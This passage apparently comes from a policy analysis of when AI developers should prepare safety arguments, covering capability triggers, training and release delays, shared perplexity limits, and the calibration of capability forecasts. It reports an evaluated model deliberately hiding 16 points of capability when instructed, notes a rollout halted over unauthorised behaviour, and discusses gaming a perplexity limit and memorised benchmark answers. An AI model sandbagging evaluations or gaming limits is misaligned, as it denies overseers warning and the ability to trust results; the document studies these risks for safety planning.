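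Astra was following instructions, so this result is not evidence that it would hide its abilities unprompted. But if a model hid 16 points and was improving by two points a week, the company would lose eight weeks of warning. The company could add 16 points to the margin, but a model that can hide 16 points may be able to hide more.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. OpenAI has retired the capture-the-flag test and another that it used to identify High models, because recent models score too close to the maximum. A company that relies on triggers has to keep building harder tests and finish each one before the old one stops being useful.

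### When the results settle nothing

Even a good test may not show which side of a threshold a model is on. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic looked for better evidence, including from a large wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous. This was partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

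In the trigger formula, the length of a trial is part of $\tau$. If a model gains two points a week, every ten weeks of testing adds 20 points to the margin. A slow, realistic trial may therefore be less useful for choosing an argument than a quick, rough test, even if it is much better science.

The evidence on Astra was mixed too. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. But OpenAI's experts had watched it break into a hardened browser and operating system. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the targets differed and OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. A success also counts for more than a failure when the threshold is about what a model can do. Still, if OpenAI had relied only on Irregular's tests, its decision would have been harder.

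A defender of waiting can reply that an ambiguous result is still useful. A company that can't show its model is below the threshold can't make an inability argument, and knows it must prepare a different one. This was Anthropic's rule in 2025. But Anthropic recognised that a model family can stay in the ambiguous zone for a long time. If every checkpoint for a year will give an ambiguous result, the company would do better to start preparing the other argument at the beginning of the year.

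### Starting only the slowest work early

The best reply to these problems is to divide the argument into tasks and give each its own trigger. Suppose again that the threshold is 80, the model gains two points a week, and the company takes up to five weeks to notice that it has passed a trigger and decide what to do. With invented lead times, the triggers would be:

| Task | Weeks from starting the task to having the whole argument ready | Trigger |
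|---|---|---|
| Secure computers and test environments | 30 | 10 |
| Build monitoring systems | 20 | 30 |
| Attack and repair the safeguards | 8 | 54 |
| Tune classifiers to the model | 3 | 64 |

The company would start the security work almost immediately, but would not pay for the last two tasks unless the model came fairly close to the threshold. In the earlier worked example, it was also cheaper to start a long task shortly before the checkpoint and drop it after a low result than to wait.

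Anthropic's 2025 policy had an early trigger of this kind. Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. That ability was well below the thresholds for automating AI research, but security takes a long time to build.

OpenAI is doing something similar in biology. Astra was below the warning level on all four current tests for Critical capability in that field. Even so, OpenAI had begun developing four detailed scenarios of how someone might misuse a Critical model, and had brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders for two days to discuss threats, tests and safeguards. This work takes fewer resources than building the safeguards, and it should also give OpenAI better tests, which will make later checkpoints more informative.

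Under this plan, the company still relies on a forecast to decide which slow tasks to start, which weakens the case for waiting. The company also needs to know how long those tasks take. Past projects offer some guide for monitoring and computer security, but $L$ is unknown for a trustworthiness argument that depends on unsolved research, so the company can't calculate a trigger. It can start the research early, but if a checkpoint shows that the model needs that argument and the research is unfinished, the only safe option is to hold the model back.

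## The case for holding the model back until an argument is ready

A company can misjudge what its model will be able to do and still cause no harm, as long as nobody uses the model before the right argument is ready. A company that prepares for a high forecast has no adequate argument if the model exceeds that forecast. One that prepares several arguments may find that none of them works in time, and one that waits for a checkpoint may learn which argument it needs too late to prepare it. But each company still controls when to train the model, when to let staff use it and when to release it. If it holds the model back, it loses time and money when the forecast is wrong, but it does not expose anyone to a model that it cannot show to be safe.

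The other plans depend on the company holding the model back if their argument isn't ready. The worked example assumed at first that the company would always do this. The cheapest plan changed once the chance of the company releasing the model anyway exceeded about 2.7%.

The idea was already part of developers' early safety policies. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises that, if a model has a certain capability, the company will have certain protections in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare them. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can support the same promise because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

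### Training, capability and use

A company can delay training, cap the capability of its models, or restrict the use of a finished model. Which of these helps depends on what is missing:

| What the company does | When it helps | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Delays training | The company cannot yet secure or monitor the model while building it | The company learns nothing new about what the model will be able to do |
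| Caps capability | Nobody knows how to show that a more capable model is safe | Developers need a measure of capability that is hard to get round |
| Restricts use of a finished model | The company knows which argument the model needs and has to finish it | The model already exists, so someone could steal it or it could cause harm inside the company |

Postponing use of the model gives a company more time to prepare an argument after a checkpoint, but delaying training and use by the same amount does not. In the earlier example, the first informative checkpoint comes in May and staff are due to start using the model in September, which leaves four months for a safeguards argument that takes six. If the company postpones use until November, it can wait for the checkpoint and still finish on time. If it instead starts training two months late, the checkpoint moves to July and staff use to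 November, so it still has only four months and has to choose an argument from a forecast.

Delaying training is more useful for work the company needs regardless of the model's capabilities, such as securing its computers. It is also the only option if the danger begins during training, as it does for a model that might be Critical.

According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Less than four weeks earlier, it had released GPT-6 Astra even though Apollo Research did not consider its own tests substantial evidence about that model's alignment. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, cites the earlier release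 as an example of why companies cannot be left to make such decisions themselves. OpenAI was able to hold a model back in both cases, but it did not always consider incomplete evidence a good enough reason to do so.

A company that withholds a finished model from its customers may still use it to build the next one. In that case, withholding the model protects the public from misuse but makes the company's next safety argument more urgent.

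### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic is now using several kinds of delay at once. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for American legislation to slow AI development and described what Anthropic was already doing. He still thought that stopping development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

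The main measures are:

| Measure | What Anthropic is holding back | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks | Training of its next frontier model | When Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| Pause in general release | New frontier models | When its misuse classifiers improve |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable | 14 days after training, though Anthropic may lengthen it |

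Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the training delay.

Anthropic is using the time to prepare. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also improving its pretraining data and, before building major algorithmic advances into training, checking whether they would make a model harder to monitor. Much of this has to happen before pretraining,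 because the company can't change the data a model has already learned from.

Reassigning staff may matter more than delaying the model, because a six-week delay would not bring a safeguards argument much closer if the same people kept doing the same work.

The 14-day wait deals with the problem of a company using an unreleased model to build its successor. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic exempts research on safety, alignment and security once it has cleared a model for internal use, so the people preparing the argument can use the model before those building its successor can.

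Scripps News reports that Amodei called these delays "costly", although Anthropic has kept releasing updated models in recent months. An earlier delay may have hurt the company more. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

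The same post points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The company had disclosed the training delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Anthropic had ended it too soon. With enough access, evaluators working inside the company could check, but thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* doubts that they yet have the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

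His more basic objection is that Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but doesn't explain how the company would find that out. "Until we are satisfied" is a weak condition for ending a delay, because the people who have to be satisfied are under pressure to finish. A company could strengthen it by writing down beforehand which tests the safeguards must pass and who outside the company has to agree.

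### A limit that several companies share

A company may find that nobody knows how to prepare the argument its next model would need. It could stop at the capability level it knows how to handle, but its competitors might not. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone.

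In a post published by OpenAI, Pachocki gives the example of a milestone as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve. He also wants developers to agree on how to attack one another's safety cases by the time these improved models are first used.

The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th token (a word or part of a word) in a test text of $n$ tokens, its perplexity is

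$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right).$$

Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better. Perplexity has fallen steadily from one generation of models to the next, and new abilities have appeared that nobody had expected. A limit on perplexity doesn't require a capability forecast, because a company can measure perplexity during pretraining and stop at the limit without knowing whether the next ability would be in biology or cybersecurity.

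Pachocki lists several weaknesses himself. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also misses progress made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and small improvements near that point could bring large gains in ability.

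*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to tokens that do occur. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, and it may not always be clear what counts as cheating.

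A worse problem is that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held. If a company then broke the agreement, or everyone relaxed it, capabilities could jump. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. Better training after pretraining might be enough to automate AI research without crossing the limit.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, and would like it to restrict algorithmic progress too. They think perplexity is harder to manipulate than a rule that lets a company proceed once it has written a viable safety case. This is a problem for holding a model back until an argument is ready, because a company under pressure could lower its standard for "ready". A perplexity limit avoids this while it is in force, but the milestone for lifting it raises the same problem, because someone has to decide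 whether the new monitoring works.

For the longer term, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such limits would be even harder to measure.

### When rivals keep going

Anthropic has held a model back before. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the company finished its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 but kept it for more safety testing, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei later said it was probably right, but "not totally clear-cut".

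Anthropic later pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough protections. But in February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped some of its conditional commitments, which it considered unworkable for one company acting alone. It turned its thresholds and the matching protections into recommendations for the whole industry. OpenAI had already said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

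The rewrite is strong evidence against relying on a company's promise to hold a model back. It is weaker evidence against holding a model back at all, since Anthropic delayed its own training nine months later without waiting for anyone else. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses, and it is most likely to do so when a competitor is about to overtake it.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter describing intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Amodei has now called for laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had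 improved to match. Such a law would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of holding a model back among American companies, though not between countries.

American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Amodei's remarks in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If so, a six-week delay would use up a noticeable part of a company's lead over its American competitors, and a six-month delay could use up all of it.

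Foreign rivals may gain less than expected from a delay, especially if the company delays only the release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely. They learn from the outputs of American models and copy methods that others have already tested. If American companies held their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might stay much the same. Limiting the computing power or methods that American companies use would shrink their lead, though it probably wouldn't eliminate it.

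This helps a government that wants every American company to wait. It doesn't do much for a single company, because its American competitors can still release their own models.

### How much time a delay wins

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, Anthropic's training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

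The estimate is so small because Anthropic's researchers can still run smaller experiments and improve their methods while one large training run is postponed. They make up most of the lost time later. Amodei accepts that this smaller-scale research offsets part of the delay.

The two to three days measure how much later some future level of capability arrives. That is the right figure for a government that wants more time to protect hospitals and power grids before then. Anthropic, however, gets at least six more weeks to secure its computers before it starts training the next model. The figure doesn't include that extra time, what the reassigned staff achieve in it, or how much the chance of an accident falls as a result. A six-week delay could be a poor way to slow AI progress and still be long enough to finish a particular safeguard.

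Waiting periods affect the date more because they recur with every new model. The estimates below all come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model and assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The last column is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Wait before using a new model for capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
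|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland adds that the estimates are very uncertain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks companies should stop altogether.

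Whether these delays are long enough depends on the argument. Six weeks would be enough to repair most weaknesses in existing classifiers, but not nearly enough to build a safeguards argument from nothing if that takes six months. For a trustworthiness argument, Amodei has suggested that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock calculate that his proposed waiting period would not add that much time. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years of delay, which would probably require an agreement with China.

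A delay can also make the safety argument harder to prepare. If Anthropic starts training in January with better methods than it had in November, its next model may be more capable than the one it postponed. Anthropic would then spend some of the six weeks preparing for that extra capability.

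## How far the top of a capability forecast can be trusted

A company that prepares for the 90th percentile assumes its model has only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding that level. If models exceed it one time in four, the company will often have the wrong argument ready. The other plans depend less on the top of the forecast, so the case for preparing for the 90th percentile is weaker if forecasters tend to set it too low.

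### Loss, scores and thresholds

Some parts of AI progress are much easier to predict than others. A developer can forecast a model's training loss, its benchmark scores, or whether it will cross a capability threshold. The choice of safety argument depends on whether the model will cross the threshold, which is the hardest of the three to predict.

Loss follows fairly regular formulas. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use one of them to compare models of different sizes:

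$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), $D$ is the amount of training text, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large both became. Researchers estimate the constants from earlier training runs, then put in the planned $N$ and $D$ for the next one. Better training methods can change the constants, so even this forecast may be wrong.

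In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own internal code. Pachocki's post, which also proposed shared limits, describes what the models could do at each level:

| Loss | Model | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | More recent models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
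| About 0.76 | A model OpenAI tested on open mathematical problems | Groundbreaking results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Unknown |

Lowering the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token only from about 37% to 47%. Yet the first model could hold a conversation, and the last could solve problems that had defeated mathematicians. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels, and he does not know what will appear next. A company could therefore predict a model's loss perfectly and still not know which safety argument it would need.

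The series itself may also be unreliable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions that OpenAI's test set is small and that a change in how its models split text into tokens may have affected the comparison.

A bigger problem, as Pachocki acknowledged, is that loss misses what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures:

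| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

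According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best score on its own index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. If the two scales are similar, 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress. A company that forecasts capability from pretraining alone could miss all 22 points, so it also has to forecast how much later training will add.

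### From release date to benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict benchmark scores directly. Their method needs only public information and has two stages.

They begin with each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. A model gains points when people prefer its answers, much as a chess player does by winning. The researchers keep only the models that set a new record when they came out, and draw a straight line through their ratings:

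$$z = ct + d,$$

where $t$ is the release date and $z$ is the rating.

Next, they take all the models with a score on the benchmark and fit an S-shaped curve that turns a rating into a score $y$:

$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}.$$

Putting a future date into the line gives a rating, and putting that rating into the curve gives the forecast. Repeating the whole procedure on 10,000 random resamples of the data shows how uncertain the forecast is.

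Before using the forecasting method, the researchers tested it on 38 existing models and six other benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, then used the oldest group to predict the second, the oldest two to predict the third, and so on. For record-setting models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points when they predicted from release date and 19.7 when they predicted from the computing power used in training. They suggest that release date captures improvements in training methods as well as growth in computing power.

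They made one set of forecasts for models running in a simple program with little tuning, and another for the best publicly known set-ups, which use better prompts and tools or more computing power. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, little tuning | Forecast for January 2026, much tuning | Best score at end of 2025 |
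|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The forecast for software was slightly too high, while the one for cybersecurity was 16 points too low. The second error is much worse for an AI company, because cybersecurity was where it would soon need a new safety argument.

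On RE-Bench, the researchers expected models to reach the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached it about a year early, although their score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks. The result fell inside the interval, but an interval of almost eight years does little to help a company decide what to prepare by September.

The forecasts for simple set-ups did worse. *Mini-SWE-agent scores up to 74% on SWE-bench* describes a program of about 100 lines with which models far exceeded the 54% forecast. By 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% with the same program, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Pimpale and colleagues had not expected a simple set-up to reach 90% until January 2028. They used a different program, which may explain part of the gap, but the newer models also needed much less help.

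The forecasters had warned that progress might be faster than they predicted, because almost all the models in their data predated reasoning models. Yet their uncertainty range had a longer tail towards late arrival than early arrival. A company choosing a safety argument needs to know how early a capability might arrive, but the resampling could not reveal a change that had barely begun to affect the data.

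### How forecasters have done

Human forecasters can allow for such a change, but they have missed some large ones. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score AI would reach by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They predicted about 13%, but the actual score was about 50%, which they had not expected until 2025.

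In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, most experts expected AI to match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A company that used this forecast to plan its biological safeguards would have started years too late, although doing well on a test is not the same as helping someone in a real laboratory.

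The 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed has a better record. Its 421 participants were mostly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. Their median forecasts were close to the results on RE-Bench (1.1 against 1.13) and FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (40% against 40.7%). Their forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high, and their forecast of 62% on Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 points too low. Epoch AI found that some participants had not extrapolated the existing Cybench trend, while others thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores.

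The survey also asked about danger thresholds, using the levels in OpenAI's 2023 safety framework:

| Would OpenAI's risk level rise during 2025? | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

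An event with a forecast probability of 30% is not very surprising, so this does not show that the forecasters were badly wrong about biology. It supports preparing for the high end of a forecast, because a company that used this forecast and prepared for the median would have ignored the high level, while one that prepared for the 90th percentile would have been ready for it.

Thresholds are also hard to forecast because a company can change them, as with persuasion. A company can also treat a model as above a threshold because it cannot rule that out, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. A developer therefore has to forecast both what the model will be able to do and how its own staff will judge ambiguous evidence.

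The newest evidence on the speed of progress is METR's November 2026 report on its review of Anthropic's internal data. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

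There had been an earlier acceleration too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. A forecast that extended the older trend would have been too low, by more each month.

Forecasts can also be too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* checks a well-known scenario of very fast progress. The length of coding tasks that models could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace in the group's central model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on its published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error. People also talk more about forecasts that fail badly than about those that turn out roughly right. Even so, forecasts have been too low in cybersecurity and biology, two of the areas where developers have their most important thresholds.

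### When the measured result is uncertain too

To check a forecast, a company has to know what the model can do, but a model's score depends heavily on the test setup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple program and 62.2% with the best public one. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI's runs gave at most 18.7%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that it significantly upgraded its testing program in February 2026, so a rise in its scores around then could come partly from the upgrade.

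Some of the questions are also faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 often failed them. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of those problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, and many of the tests rejected correct solutions. A model without inside knowledge should therefore struggle to score much above 84%, though Epoch AI puts the share of faulty questions at 5–10%.

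Models later scored 97%, probably in part because they had seen some of the answers. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce an original fix or specific details of a problem from memory. A forecaster who predicted 85% for 2026 may therefore have underestimated the score without being far wrong about the models' ability.

Near the top of a benchmark, small differences in score can also reflect large differences in ability. On the S-shaped curve that Pimpale and colleagues use, going from 87% to 97% takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 83%. A 90th percentile only a few points above the median score can therefore represent much greater ability, while a wider gap elsewhere on the curve can represent a smaller difference. It is better to forecast the underlying ability and then convert it to a score.

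Eventually a test stops measuring progress. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, contain errors, so the newsletter Understanding AI puts the highest legitimate score at around 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% two years later. Anyone forecasting from MMLU would have thought progress was almost over.

Tests of long tasks have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure. If a forecaster had put the 90th percentile at 30 hours, nobody could have checked whether the model exceeded it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

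Combining many benchmarks reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 on its index, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, that interval covers about six months of progress.

### Testing a 90th percentile

A company can check its forecasters' calibration by having them record a 90th-percentile forecast of each model's capability before the model is finished, then counting how many models exceed their forecasts. If the forecasters are well calibrated, about one model in ten will do so.

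A company finishes few models, so it has little evidence about how reliable its forecasts are. The table shows what it can learn from a record with no misses, meaning that no model has exceeded the stated level. The last column gives the highest miss rate still plausible by the usual 95% standard.

| Models in a row without a miss | Chance of this record if the level is really the 90th percentile | Chance if it is really the 75th | Highest plausible miss rate |
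|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 42% | 63% |
| 5 | 59% | 24% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 6% | 26% |
| 29 | 5% | Below 0.1% | 10% |

After five models without a miss, the true miss rate could still be 45%. The company would need 29 models in a row without a miss to show that the rate is no higher than 10%, and 299 to check a 99th percentile in the same way.

Misses are easier to interpret when there are several. If the level really is the 90th percentile, three or more models out of ten will exceed it only 7% of the time. But a forecaster whose "90th percentile" is really the 75th has a 24% chance of at most one miss in ten, which looks like a good record. The company would need about 40 independent forecasts to distinguish the two reliably. If it rejected any forecaster with eight or more misses out of 40, it would catch the bad one about 82% of the time and wrongly reject the good one about 4% of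 the time.

Extra forecasts for the same model add less information than independent ones would, because a new training method can raise many scores at once. If the company forecasts five benchmarks for each of four models, and the errors on benchmarks for the same model have a correlation of 0.6, its 20 forecasts contain about as much information as six independent ones.

The 2025 survey has a stronger form of this problem. Participants could give 80% intervals, which normally run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The result fell within 87% of the intervals for SWE-bench Verified and 70% of those for Cybench. Because the median Cybench forecast was so low, most of the intervals that missed were probably too low. If nearly all of them were, the result exceeded the 90th percentile of almost 30% of these forecasters. But the 130 Cybench intervals were all about one result in one year, so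 they are better evidence of how much the forecasters disagreed than of how often such intervals contain the result.

Counting misses can also reward a useless forecaster, who could state an impossibly high level nine times and an impossibly low one the tenth. The company can prevent this by scoring each forecast with the newsvendor cost from earlier. With a stated level $q$ and a result $C$, the score for a 90th percentile is

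$$9\max(C-q,\,0) + \max(q-C,\,0),$$

where lower is better. If the result is 82, a forecaster who said 70 scores 9 × 12 = 108, and one who said 95 scores 13. In the long run, a forecaster gets the best score by stating the true 90th percentile. This uses the size of each miss as well as the number, but a handful of models is still very little evidence.

### Widening the forecast

A company cannot prove that its 90th percentile is right, so it should usually raise that estimate. Its own past errors are a good first guide to how far. If the next error is as likely as any earlier one to be the largest, the chance that it exceeds all $n$ earlier errors is $1/(n+1)$. Adding the largest of four past underestimates to the new forecast therefore gives an 80th percentile. The company needs nine past errors for a 90th percentile and 99 for a 99th. With fewer, it has to assume something about the shape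 of the error distribution.

The Cybench forecast shows how much the assumed distribution of errors matters. The central forecast with much tuning was 66%, and the method's typical error in earlier tests on other benchmarks was 9.5 points. If errors follow a normal distribution, the 90th percentile is 1.28 times the typical error above the centre, which gives 78%, below the actual score of 82%.

But the researchers had only three test periods. If the company treats the three errors as independent, it should use Student's t-distribution, which accounts for uncertainty about the size of the typical error. The multiplier then rises to 1.64 and the 90th percentile to 82%, which matches the result partly by luck.

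The forecast was also made 11 months ahead, while some of the test periods covered only two. If errors grow with the square root of time, the margin for 11 months should be about 2.3 times the margin for two. With a normal distribution, this wider margin puts the 90th percentile at 95%. The same central forecast can have a 90th percentile anywhere from 78% to 95%, depending on assumptions that the data can barely test.

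The company can learn little about a sudden acceleration from forecast errors made while progress was steady, so it should add that possibility separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its best model scores 150 on a capability index, the trend is 14 points a year, and forecasts a year ahead have a typical error of 4 points. The median forecast is then 164 and the 90th percentile is 169. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that progress will be twice as fast, in which case the forecast would be centred on 178. Including that chance raises the overall median by only about one point, to 165, but the 90th percentile by nine, to 178.

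A 20% chance of another acceleration does not seem excessive after two in less than three years. Forecasters who agree about the most likely outcome can therefore disagree greatly about the top of the forecast. A company that asks them only for a best guess will not learn of this disagreement, so it should also ask how likely the trend is to change.

It should also ask directly for the probability of each threshold. In the March forecast, moving one percentage point of probability from High to Critical would change the 90th percentile, and therefore which argument to prepare.

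The company can widen its forecasts too much. If it widens every forecast until the top level is above the 90th percentile, it will prepare the most demanding argument every time, and the forecasts will no longer help it choose.

### What each plan loses if the top is too low

In the earlier worked example, the company thought there was a 10% chance that its model would need a trustworthiness argument. Suppose the true chance is 20%, with 30% for safeguards and 50% for inability. Leaving out harm to other people, the expected costs change as follows:

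| Plan | Cost if the chance is 10% ($m) | Cost if it is 20% ($m) | Increase ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare up to the 90th percentile (inability and safeguards) | 68 | 114 | 46 |
| Prepare all three arguments | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect checkpoint | 65.2 | 99 | 33.8 |
| Start nothing and hold the model back | 137.2 | 179 | 41.8 |

The company that prepares for a high forecast loses the most, because it chose not to prepare an argument for the most capable models, and these are twice as common as it thought. It also gets no warning before the final tests. Widening the forecast would have protected it, because with the chance of such a model at 20%, a model at the 90th percentile requires the trustworthiness argument.

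Preparing all three arguments costs the same as before and is now the cheapest plan. The cost of the mixed plan, which starts safeguards early, rises from $55.2m to $89m. But a company with a low forecast might never have started the third argument, or might have dropped it after an early review, if it chose by expected cost instead of minimax regret.

A company that waits can correct its forecast of the model's level at the checkpoint, but it is more exposed to an error in the forecast growth rate. In the earlier trigger table, a company that expected the model to gain two points a week and needed 20 weeks to prepare started work at a score of 30, with the threshold at 80. If the model gains four points a week instead, it can cross the threshold after 12.5 weeks. The argument may take 25 weeks to be ready, including the time to notice and decide, so it would be up to 12.5 weeks late.

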